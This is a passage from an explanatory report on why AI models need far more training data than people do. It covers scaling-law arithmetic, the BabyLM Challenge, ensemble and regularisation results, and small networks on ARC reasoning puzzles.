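The benefit of prior knowledge is easier to measure in a video game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. They then changed how the game looked without changing its structure or the shortest route through it, and had 120 different people play each version.

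| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
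| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the experimenters had to raise the pay, and several who finished said they had simply memorised the level. Since the people who gave up were probably slower than average, the 20-minute figure may be too low.

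*Dissolving* concludes from this that most comparisons between people and machines are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already has almost two decades of practice with objects, movement and other people, while the network starts with none. Gwern agrees that networks look roughly as efficient as people and animals when both start from a similar point, and mentions an experiment that compared a network with newborn chicks raised in virtual reality.

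But the numbers in the game experiment support a more modest conclusion. Dubey and colleagues also ran a learning program on a smaller game, and it needed about 4 million actions. People needed about 3,000, or 6,500 when the pictures had lost their meaning. In the larger game, which was too hard for the program, hiding all the cues made people about 11 times slower. If the same slowdown applied to the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 actions, still 120 times fewer than the program.

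Players in the hardest version kept some of their knowledge, because objects still fell and the left arrow still moved them left. Better learning therefore doesn't explain all of the remaining factor of 120. The program also dates from 2017, and newer ones learn from much less play.

### Practice in the head

Many of the newer programs need less data because they learn partly from simulated play. A program uses a small amount of real play to learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It then tries out thousands of moves inside the world model, which takes computation but no further real play.

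*Dissolving* describes two examples. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps, by training on 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game itself. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 beats the human score on 15. That is close to the survey milestone, but two hours is six times the 20 minutes of practice the milestone specified. EfficientZero V2 does worst where rewards are rare and a player has to explore sensibly, as in Private Eye, where it scores 100 and people score about 70,000.

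Developers of large language models have made little use of this. Their models practise on real problems with real checks, since running a piece of code usually takes less computation than predicting its result. According to the post, the gap should therefore shrink once large models can plan and practise inside a world model.

Byrnes objects that imagined practice doesn't eliminate the gap in how much practice models and people need. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games. Even if later work showed that it could simulate all but 100 of them internally, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. People have no time for anything similar, because someone replaying a chess game in their head is not paying much attention to anything else.

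Brain researchers associate sleep with replaying the day's events. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model on each infant's recordings, one day at a time and in the original order, and ended each day by replaying some speech from earlier days. The models matched the growth of the children's vocabularies only with this replay, though the speech was cleaner than what the children heard because a computer voice read out the transcripts. But sleep takes up only about a third of a person's life, so unless the brain replays events much faster than they happened, replay can't multiply a person's experience nearly as much as Atari programs multiply their real play.

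### Would a bigger network need less data?

The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. *Dissolving* treats each synapse as a parameter, which makes the brain 15 times larger than Claude Mythos, with its rumoured 10 trillion parameters. Larger networks need less data to reach a given loss. If a brain has little data but can grow more connections, it should therefore be very large relative to the data it receives, and the human brain is.

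The scaling law from the last section shows how much this could save. The model's avoidable loss is the sum of a size penalty, A/N^α, and a data penalty, B/D^β. When a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation between parameters and data in the best way, shifting a little more towards either one brings no gain. At that point

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

so the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + β/α) times the data penalty.

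Now suppose the network has unlimited parameters, which makes the size penalty zero. To keep the same loss, the data penalty can grow until it equals the old total. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this allows,

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

and therefore

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The result is about 8.5 with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues reported in 2022, and about 7 with the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Patel, who first made this argument, rounds it to 10.

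The result does not depend much on the exact constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β are nearly equal in practice, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) assumes they are exactly equal in its own fit. If they are equal, the factor simplifies to 2^(1/β), which is about 7 when β is 0.36, halfway between the two corrected exponents. A factor of 100,000 would require a β of about 0.06.

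A network of unlimited size could match Chinchilla with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, but that is still nearly 2,000 times what a 12-year-old has heard. The 15-fold difference in size between Mythos and the brain would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 4. Counting each synapse as a thousand parameters wouldn't close the gap, because greater size can cut the data needed by a factor of at most about 7.

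The factor is larger for a model trained on more than the optimal amount of data. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has ten times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Its size penalty is 0.072 and its data penalty is only 0.028, so a network of unlimited size could match it with about 640 billion tokens, or 31 times fewer.

This may explain driving better than it explains language. Tesla's current on-board computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most. A network that small needs a lot of data to make up for its size, and if a network is too small, no amount of data will make up for it.

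All these calculations assume that the formula holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to networks with at most 16 billion parameters, and its predictions can be inaccurate even within that range. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted it to the smaller runs in the same data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions were noticeably worse than the fit to the full data had suggested, and they got worse as the gap in computation grew.

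The formula also fits worst for networks that are large for their data, which is the case that matters here. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because their losses were unexpectedly high, for unknown reasons. If very large networks do that badly on little data, the saving is smaller than 7. A brain with 150 trillion synapses that learns from 100 million words has 1.5 million synapses per word, which is far more extreme than those runs.

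Another possibility is that big networks need a different kind of training. Gwern proposes training an extremely large network briefly on a small, varied dataset, with unusually large adjustments to its parameters. Such a network might follow a different scaling curve. Nobody has shown this at scale, and Gwern considers the idea unlikely.

A deeper problem is that the calculation holds the loss fixed, and people are bad at predicting the next token. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to do it better. People can reason well after 100 million words without reaching a frontier model's loss, so a formula for loss can't show how little data reasoning requires. It does show that making today's networks bigger, while training them in the same way, will not close the gap.

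### How much of the gap is left?

*Dissolving* concludes that its explanations together look adequate, and that the remaining work is mostly adding known parts such as world models, replay and better continual learning. But it doesn't estimate each explanation's effect and multiply the estimates together, and the existing estimates cover only part of the gap. Size and overtraining might account for a factor of about 30, which would leave a factor of 3,000 to 30,000 to be explained by prior knowledge, the senses and imagined practice. Nobody has measured how much any of these reduces the data a child needs to learn language.

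The post is more convincing when it argues that some suspected causes are unlikely, such as the brain having a much better rule for adjusting its connections than the one developers use. Researchers have proposed many rules that a real brain could follow, but none has beaten the standard one on large networks.

Byrnes thinks it is coherent but wrong to treat the brain as an enormous language model, because brains keep learning throughout life and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. To make the comparison fair, he imagines giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car with very little instruction. He says no existing program could then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have done this, because it would be far easier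 than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

In reply, the post's author put the chance at about 60 percent that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current computer. Two years is far more than 30 hours, and the author admits that a few ideas are still missing. So the two agree that current methods lack something. They disagree about how unfamiliar it will look, and about how much computation it will need. (Byrnes expects very little, which bears on how suddenly it could arrive.)

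### Does useful work require human-like learning?

A company can afford to train a model very inefficiently because it only has to train it once. Patel makes this argument even though he takes the gap more seriously than most. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer, because that person could work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model on all of them and spread the cost over billions of uses. If teaching a skill costs $50 million and customers use it a billion times, training adds five cents to each use.

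Data efficiency matters little when models can practise quickly and in bulk. AlphaStar, for example, played 13,300 years of games in 44 days. Models can practise this way in mathematics and programming too. Much office work is also common enough that developers can train models on it directly. *Dissolving* even claims that models could remain 100 times less data-efficient than people forever and still automate jobs rapidly.

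The same arithmetic makes rare skills expensive. If only a thousand people ever need the $50 million skill, it costs $50,000 per person. Some of what makes an employee valuable is rarer still, such as knowing which of a firm's suppliers always sends the wrong invoice. No one else needs that knowledge, so the firm would have to pay the whole cost of training a model on it. A person picks it up in a week without planned teaching.

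Physical work poses a different problem because practice is slow. Patel points out that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of these remote-control demonstrations, but robots trained on them still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. A large budget helps less here than in mathematics, because a robot can't practise a task in a real kitchen a million times overnight.

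The main dispute is how much of a typical office job is unfamiliar in this way, and Patel thinks the share varies by job. Machines took over much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents long before modern AI because it was predictable, but software engineers face problems every day that are quite unlike anything in the training data. In June 2026 he said he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was at the time, partly because AI makes them more productive.

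Some of these problems can be partly solved without human-like learning. A firm can write down what it knows about its suppliers and put the notes in the prompt. This works well for facts but less well for skills, because an experienced editor can't write down everything that makes a cut feel right, and a model that reads the notes still hasn't practised. According to *Dissolving*, the jobs that would stay safe are those that change faster than a developer can retrain the model and where notes in the prompt are not enough. There will be fewer such jobs if retraining gets cheaper, even if models never become more data-efficient.

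AI companies also plan to automate AI research first and leave the data problem to the automated researchers. This works only if AI research doesn't itself require human-like learning. That is plausible for the parts with a clear measure of success, such as making a training run faster, because a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. It is less plausible for choosing which large experiment to run, because each attempt is expensive and there are few past examples to learn from.

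Data efficiency matters more to some forecasts than to others. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and still need a million times as much text as a child, if its work supplies enough practice. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including rare and physical ones, so it is much harder to reach without better learning. One commenter on the LessWrong post expects that if nobody finds a better method, further scaling will still produce AGI, but a "hobbled" kind that learns deep skills slowly and so doesn't quickly lead to superintelligence.

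## Can a model learn language from as many words as a child hears?

In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on no more words than a child hears. These models learn a lot of English grammar, though less than people know, and very little about the world. Other researchers fix the amount of text but use far more computation on it, which has cut the data a model needs to as little as a tenth.

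### The BabyLM Challenge

Entrants to the BabyLM Challenge may train models on up to 100 million words in the Strict track and up to 10 million in the Strict-Small track. They can choose their own text or use a collection from the organisers. The larger collection contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of Simple English Wikipedia, and some adult conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

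In the first two editions, a model could train on its text any number of times. Since 2025 the limit has been about ten passes, or 1 billion words in total for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the limit in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. Entries that used more computation had done better in 2024, which favoured well-funded groups, and children do not hear the same input hundreds of times. Ten passes is still more repetition than a child gets, since a child hears most sentences once.

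The 2026 edition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. It also lets entrants in the main tracks use feedback from a larger model, or pictures. The words the larger model writes count towards the limit, but that model was trained on far more text than any child hears, so a good result that relies on its feedback is weaker evidence of data efficiency.

The best-known test is BLiMP, which consists of minimal pairs. These are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as:

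- The dogs behind the fence are barking.
- The dogs behind the fence is barking.

For a model that predicts the next token, a program calculates each sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence is more probable, so guessing scores 50 percent on average. In this example, a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose wrongly, because "fence" is singular. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 kinds of grammatical construction. Because the two sentences in a pair mean nearly the same thing, a difference in probability should mostly reflect grammar.

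Other tests measure knowledge. EWoK covers everyday facts about the physical and social world. COMPS tests whether a model applies facts about familiar categories to invented words. For example, if told that a "blicket" is a kind of bird, the model should infer that a blicket has feathers.

Since 2025 the organisers have also tested how closely models resemble people. One test measures how well a model's surprisal (its loss on a single word) predicts how long people spend reading that word. Another compares when models and children learn particular words. A third checks whether models prefer the same past tense as people do for invented verbs such as "veed" ("ved", "veeded" or "vode").

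### How the winners compare with people

On BLiMP, one person typically agrees with the official answers about 90 percent of the time, and the combined answers of 20 people agree 96 percent of the time. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares these figures with past winners' scores. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) gives scores for 2025. For 2026, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best English score on the public leaderboard in early May, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a later entry in the smaller track.

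| Edition | Model | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT (winner) | 80% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT (winner) | 81% | 86% |
| 2025 | GPT-BERT, retrained by the organisers | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 2025 | AMLM Hard Decay (winner on ability, Strict-Small) | 71.4% | – |
| 2026 | Leaderboard entries | 72.34% (eighth of 127) | 80.75% (best in early May) |

The original GPT-BERT went through its text more than ten times and took two-thirds of it from outside the organisers' collection. The organisers retrained it on their own text within the new limit, so the fall in 2025 doesn't mean that the designs got worse. Differences in scoring may also have contributed to the fall.

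Even so, progress since 2024 has been slow. The organisers use the retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline, and no 2025 entry in the Strict track beat it. The top entry on the ability tests, Simple Diffusion, averaged 58.4, while the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0. In Strict-Small, the winner beat the best baseline by one point, 58.3 to 57.3. One 2026 entry, described in *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), scored 76.62 percent on BLiMP, again below the strongest GPT-BERT.

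Charpentier and colleagues report that some of the 2025 models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. If so, a shortage of text cannot be the main reason the small models score below people on this test. The test itself may be part of the reason, since individual people disagree with the official answer on about one sentence pair in ten.

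A hundred million words seem to be enough for a model to learn much of the grammar of English, but not much of what English speakers know about the world. On EWoK, a test of world knowledge where guessing earns 50 percent, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports a score of 59.54 percent, the highest in the Strict track at the time of submission. The 2025 models also scored below both people and the large Llama model on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another.

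### What the winning designs changed

GPT-BERT combines next-token prediction with masked training, which hides some of the tokens in a passage and trains the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. In masked training, the model predicts each hidden token at the position just before it, the same format as next-token prediction, so a single network can learn both tasks. The developers choose how much of the training uses each.

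AMLM Hard Decay, the 2025 Strict-Small winner, uses adaptive masking, which hides a token less often once the model predicts it well, so training concentrates on the tokens the model still gets wrong. Simple Diffusion is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore passages missing anywhere from a few to nearly all of their tokens. ELC-BERT instead changed the network, letting each layer draw on any combination of the layers below it.

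Masking probably helps because it creates many different prediction tasks from each sentence. A model that predicts the next token gets the same task every time it rereads a passage, and can eventually memorise the answers. Xu and colleagues, whose masking method appeared in an earlier section, used a simplified mathematical model to show that ordinary training can reduce its error almost entirely by relying on details peculiar to each passage. When masking hides those details some of the time, the model has to use patterns that also apply to new text.

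Masked designs also did well in a separate competition. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the winners of all three tracks were encoder-only models, which read in both directions and usually learn by masking. However, a model that expects words on both sides of a gap is poorly suited to writing text from left to right.

Models with higher ability scores were not always more human-like. AMLM Hard Decay scored 8.4 on the 2025 tests of human likeness, while a plain GPT-2 with much lower ability scores reached 19.8. In the other tracks, models with higher ability scores did tend to be more human-like.

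The most popular idea in 2025 was again curriculum learning, or ordering the training text from easy to hard, roughly as children hear it. Entrants have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, but Bazin and colleagues found no consistent improvement. This is likely because text that is hard for a child is not always hard for a model. For example, a long sentence made of common phrases may be easier to predict than a short one with an unusual name. Ordering the text by the model's own progress has worked better, and adaptive masking follows a similar principle.

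None of these designs gave the models reliable in-context learning. The organisers had hoped to replace the tests that require extra training with ones that need only a prompt, but concluded that models trained on so little text could not do the prompt-only tests. Charpentier and colleagues point to earlier research on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction heads appear only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The ten-pass rule limits a Strict model to about 1.3 billion, so the rule may be part of the problem.

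If in-context learning depends on earlier training on billions of tokens, a model can learn quickly from a prompt only after that long, slow training. Choshen and colleagues still described the problem as open in 2026.

### Do these models learn grammar as children do?

Bazin and colleagues found that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matched people on any test of syntax, even though children seem to process sentences like adults by age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

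The models do worst on the constructions that linguists consider most revealing. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the "is" of the main clause to the front and says "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who always moved the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Simple questions fit both rules. Many linguists argue that children rarely hear the sentences that would tell the rules apart, and that some knowledge of grammar must therefore be innate.

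Models trained on about 10 million words of transcribed conversation with children failed to learn the main-clause rule. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 scored 65 percent on PoSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs for such constructions. It barely beat guessing on the question-formation part, and did no better with 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues say these failures mean that present models haven't shown grammar can be learned without innate help, but don't prove that grammar is innate.

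However, the studies they reviewed mostly ran these harder tests on models with plain designs. With 100 million words, GPT-2 reaches only 75 percent on BLiMP, compared with 86 percent for the original GPT-BERT. The best designs might therefore do better on questions too. Bazin and colleagues also argue that high scores on syntax still require more training data than a human gets. The comparison with Llama suggests that even a vast amount of data may not be enough on BLiMP, in which case the problem may be the design or the test.

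Their other main finding is that training on child-like data makes little consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. The 2025 Strict-Small winner was not trained on any speech to children. In another study, however, GPT-2 did better when trained on text chosen to resemble a child's experience than on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that if these models learned as children do, making their training more like childhood should clearly improve them.

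Transcripts, though, leave out much of what a child experiences, such as gestures, tone of voice and whatever the speaker is pointing at. Adding pictures has not solved this so far, since no entry in the competition's former track for text and images beat the organisers' baselines. The organisers suspect this was partly because they supplied preprocessed images, which restricted what entrants could do.

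Models trained on 100 million words are also far behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge this but are more hopeful about the competition as a whole, because they found that better objectives and designs could beat more computation. They concluded that there is still room for new ideas. BabyLM's organisers also hope that techniques developed on small amounts of text will improve larger models.

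The low scores matter more than the finding about child-like data when predicting what AI will be able to do. A developer who wants a fluent model doesn't care whether it learned from speech to young children or from an encyclopedia. But the finding is a reason not to treat a good BLiMP score as evidence of human-like learning.

### What unlimited computation can add

BabyLM models take little computation to train. Gülbahar and colleagues note that a competitive model for the 10-million-word track can be trained in minutes on a single graphics processor. Choshen and colleagues think entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does. So models might learn more from the same text if developers used far more computation on each word.

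Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* with 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words. They first used extra computation in the usual ways, by making more passes through the text and enlarging the network. Both eventually led to overfitting, in which a network memorises accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss on new text was about 3.75.

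Most of the remedy was stronger regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, at up to about 30 times its usual strength. Bigger networks then always did better. The fitted curve was

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. According to this curve, even an infinitely large network would not get below 3.43.

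Kim and colleagues got past that limit with ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, each trained separately on the same text from different random starting parameters. Together, three networks with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single network of infinite size. One theory is that a single network tends to learn one set of useful patterns, while separate networks learn different ones. The team estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many infinitely large networks would reach a loss of 3.17.

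To express this as a saving in data, they also trained networks with the standard method on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the losses. According to the curve, the standard method would need 5.17 times as many tokens as the ensemble to reach a loss of 3.17, but nobody can build that ensemble. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much data to match the best ensemble they actually trained, which had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, and 2.09 times as much to match a single network with strong regularisation.

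Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a smaller model can keep much of the improvement. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained a single network of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the generated and original text. The single network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Even text generated by one network improved a new network of the same size, although the first network had learned from the same 200 million tokens.

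They also reported a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency when teaching mathematics to an existing model. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on 73 billion. The 17.5-fold figure overstates the benefit of ensembling, because the comparison model used default settings. Better settings and repeated passes over the data had raised a single model's score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent without an ensemble.

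The largest gain in data efficiency reported for training from scratch comes from Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens, about 77 million words, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. The main tracks limit training time, but one has almost no limit. On March 19, 2026, three weeks after the first entry, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, a tenfold gain.

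The contest's starting model had a loss of 3.402. Averaging eight such models lowered the loss to 3.264, and by late April the record was 3.001. Entrants reached it by using larger ensembles, training each new model partly to imitate the previous one, and passing the text through some of the network's layers several times.

This tenfold gain is not directly comparable to the fivefold gain from Kim and colleagues, because each depends on how good the standard model was. Kim and colleagues had already tuned their standard model for size and number of passes through the data. A poorly tuned standard model needs more data to match a new method, which makes that method look better.

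Gülbahar and colleagues studied recursive transformers, which also reuse layers. A recursive transformer sends each token through the same block repeatedly, up to 32 times in their experiments, rather than through a stack of different layers. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the text. They also shrank the part of the network that stores the vocabulary, because it can take up most of a small model's parameters.

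The improvement was modest. With 10 million words, the recursive model scored 70.95 percent on BLiMP, compared with 70.09 for the best standard model. With 100 million words, the largest recursive model scored 80.70 with a third as many parameters as the best standard model, which scored 79.71. In one experiment, the average score rose as the number of repetitions increased to 16, then fell slightly with more.

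Gülbahar and colleagues did not convert their test scores into equivalent amounts of text, but a rough conversion is possible. Ten times the text raised the standard model's BLiMP score by 9.6 points. If each doubling of the text adds the same number of points, the recursive design's advantage of about one point is worth roughly 25 percent more text. Xu and colleagues found a similar gain, about 1.3 times, from adding masking to strong weight decay. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) suggests that repetition saves parameters more than it saves data. Its model, with 12 million parameters, scored 71.19 percent on BLiMP, about the same as a GPT-BERT with 31 million.

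### How much of the gap these gains close

Frontier models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, a gap of five to six powers of ten. The Slowrun's tenfold gain closes one of those powers. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained closes a little over half of one, and masking or recursion closes about a tenth of one.

Multiplying these figures would overstate the total gain. Q Labs based its starting model on the work of Kim and colleagues, and its records also rely on ensembles, so the tenfold gain already includes much of the fivefold one. It also includes some repetition of layers.

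The fitted curves show how far there is to go. Suppose the standard method and a new one both follow the formula

L = E + A/D^α

with the same E and α, but a smaller A for the new method. If the new method uses D tokens, the standard method needs D′ tokens to reach the same loss, where

D′/D = (A_standard / A_new)^(1/α)

Kim and colleagues found α to be about 0.235, so a method that cuts the avoidable part of the loss by a third helps as much as having more than five times as much data. To match the effect of 100,000 times as much data, a method would have to make the avoidable loss 15 times smaller. The unavoidable part, E, is about 1.9, so the standard method's loss of 3.75 on 200 million tokens would have to fall to about 2.02. Kim and colleagues expect infinitely many networks to reach 3.17 at best.

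This target is probably too strict, because people speak fluently without predicting text nearly that well. The BLiMP results also suggest that a model can learn basic grammar from far fewer than trillions of tokens. The orders of magnitude more text used beyond that matter more for knowledge, reasoning and perhaps in-context learning. None of these studies shows how much text a model would need to learn those with a better method.

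It is also unclear whether the gains would hold in larger models. Kim and colleagues' curves imply that the fivefold gain would stay about the same as the amount of text grows, but they were fitted to only four amounts of text. The largest was 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 9,000 times that. Q Labs chose 100 million tokens partly in the hope that winning methods would work at larger scales, but it calls this an open question.

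METR (2026) discusses a related contest to train a small model as fast as possible. It warns that work on models with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from the work that matters for models with over 100 billion. It adds that a list of records includes only the ideas that worked. When many people try many changes against the same test, some will succeed partly by luck.

Regularisation and ensembles help most when a model rereads a small amount of text until it starts to memorise it. Frontier models see most of their text only once or a few times, so these methods should help them less, at least until developers run short of new text. But small experiments can also underestimate a method. Masking, for example, helped most in the largest networks that Xu and colleagues trained.

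Cost is another obstacle at large scale. The April Slowrun record took 68 hours on four machines with eight processors each, and used tens of thousands of times the computation of a single ordinary pass through the text. Based on the price Q Labs gives for its starting model, the run cost about $4,200, which many research groups could afford. But no company could multiply the cost of its largest training run by anything close to tens of thousands.

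## Can a system learn to reason from a few examples?

The BabyLM models could not reliably pick up a new task from a prompt, although people do this all the time. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test of that ability, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Skill at any one task is a poor guide to intelligence, because even an inefficient learner can gain the skill with enough practice. Large pretrained models score much higher on ARC tests than data-efficient designs do.

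### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In this small invented example, G is a green cell, R is a red one and a dot is an empty one:

```
First pair           Second pair          New grid
G . .     . . G      . . .     . . .      R . .     ? ? ?
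. . .  →  . . .      . . .  →  . . .      . G .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     . . .      G R .     . R G      G . .     ? ? ?
```

In the first pair, the green cell might have slid to the right edge, the grid might have turned clockwise, or the output might be a mirror image. Only the mirror image also fits the second pair, because sliding would have kept green to the left of red and turning would have moved both cells to the left side. The answer therefore has red in the top right corner and green in the centre and bottom right corner.

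Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) explains that every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help, and that the puzzles need only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 and uses rules with several steps.

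Bigger networks and more pretraining barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose when developers let models adapt during the test. One method, test-time training, adjusts a model's parameters on the example pairs of the puzzle it has to solve, and it reached 53.5 percent in the 2024 contest. The other is to let the model reason for longer. A preview of OpenAI's o3 did this in December 2024 and scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation.

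### Tiny networks that revise their answers

In 2025 two very small networks did surprisingly well without any pretraining on text. Guan Wang and colleagues, at the company Sapient Intelligence, built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. It consists of a fast network and a slow one, and solves a puzzle as follows:

1. The program turns the input grid into tokens and adds a learned tag that identifies the puzzle.
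2. The fast network updates its working state several times, using the grid and the slow network's current state.
3. The slow network updates its own state once, using the fast network's result, and the fast network continues from there.
4. After a few such cycles, the model produces a complete answer grid.
5. The model keeps both states and repeats the whole procedure up to 16 times, which lets it correct its earlier answers.

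HRM trains on the example pairs, including those of the test puzzles, instead of reading them from a prompt. It trains on up to a thousand variants, made by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. The network uses a tag to identify which puzzle's rule to apply. HRM scored 40.3 percent on the public test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 5 percent on those of ARC-AGI-2.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, is simpler. It is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, and it keeps a current answer and a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad several times, based on the question, the current answer and the old scratchpad, and then uses the result to improve the answer. It repeats this until it has passed through the same two layers hundreds of times. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after each major round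 of revision, so the network learns to improve a bad answer instead of having to get it right in one step. ARC Prize, which gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards, reports that the model scores about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

The network is tiny because a larger one did worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the two-layer version solved 87.4 percent of hard Sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer version solved 79.5 percent. With so few training examples, the larger network probably memorised more of them.

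HRM's two-speed hierarchy turned out to matter little. ARC Prize tested HRM in August 2025 and found that an ordinary transformer of the same size, the type of network used in large language models, came within about five percentage points of it. Repeated revision mattered much more. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites results from that analysis in which correcting the model after every round, instead of once, raised accuracy from 19 to 39 percent, while the hierarchy added only about three points. HRM also did worse on puzzles its developers could not see, scoring 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

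The same analysis tested how much HRM gains from practice on other puzzles. When the model trained only on the example pairs of the test puzzles, it still scored 31 percent, about three-quarters of the 41 percent it scored after full training. CompressARC also solves some puzzles without training on others. It trains a new network on each puzzle, and ARC Prize reports that it scores 20 to 34 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

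Even repeated revision may not be necessary. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trains a small, plain transformer from scratch on the same kind of material, with a learned tag for each puzzle. The model matches TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1 after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card. Vakde's transformer, HRM and TRM all use these tags and train at length on each puzzle's own examples, which probably explains more of their success than any particular method of reasoning.

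| System | Design | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | A new network for each puzzle | 20–34% | About 4% |
| HRM | Fast and slow networks, 27 million parameters | 40.3% | 5% |
| Vakde's transformer | Plain transformer | 44% | 7% |
| TRM | One two-layer network, 7 million parameters | About 45% | About 8% |
| Simplified TRM | Simpler version of TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM | Recursive network with four blocks instead of two | 53.8% (one attempt) | 16.0% (one attempt) |

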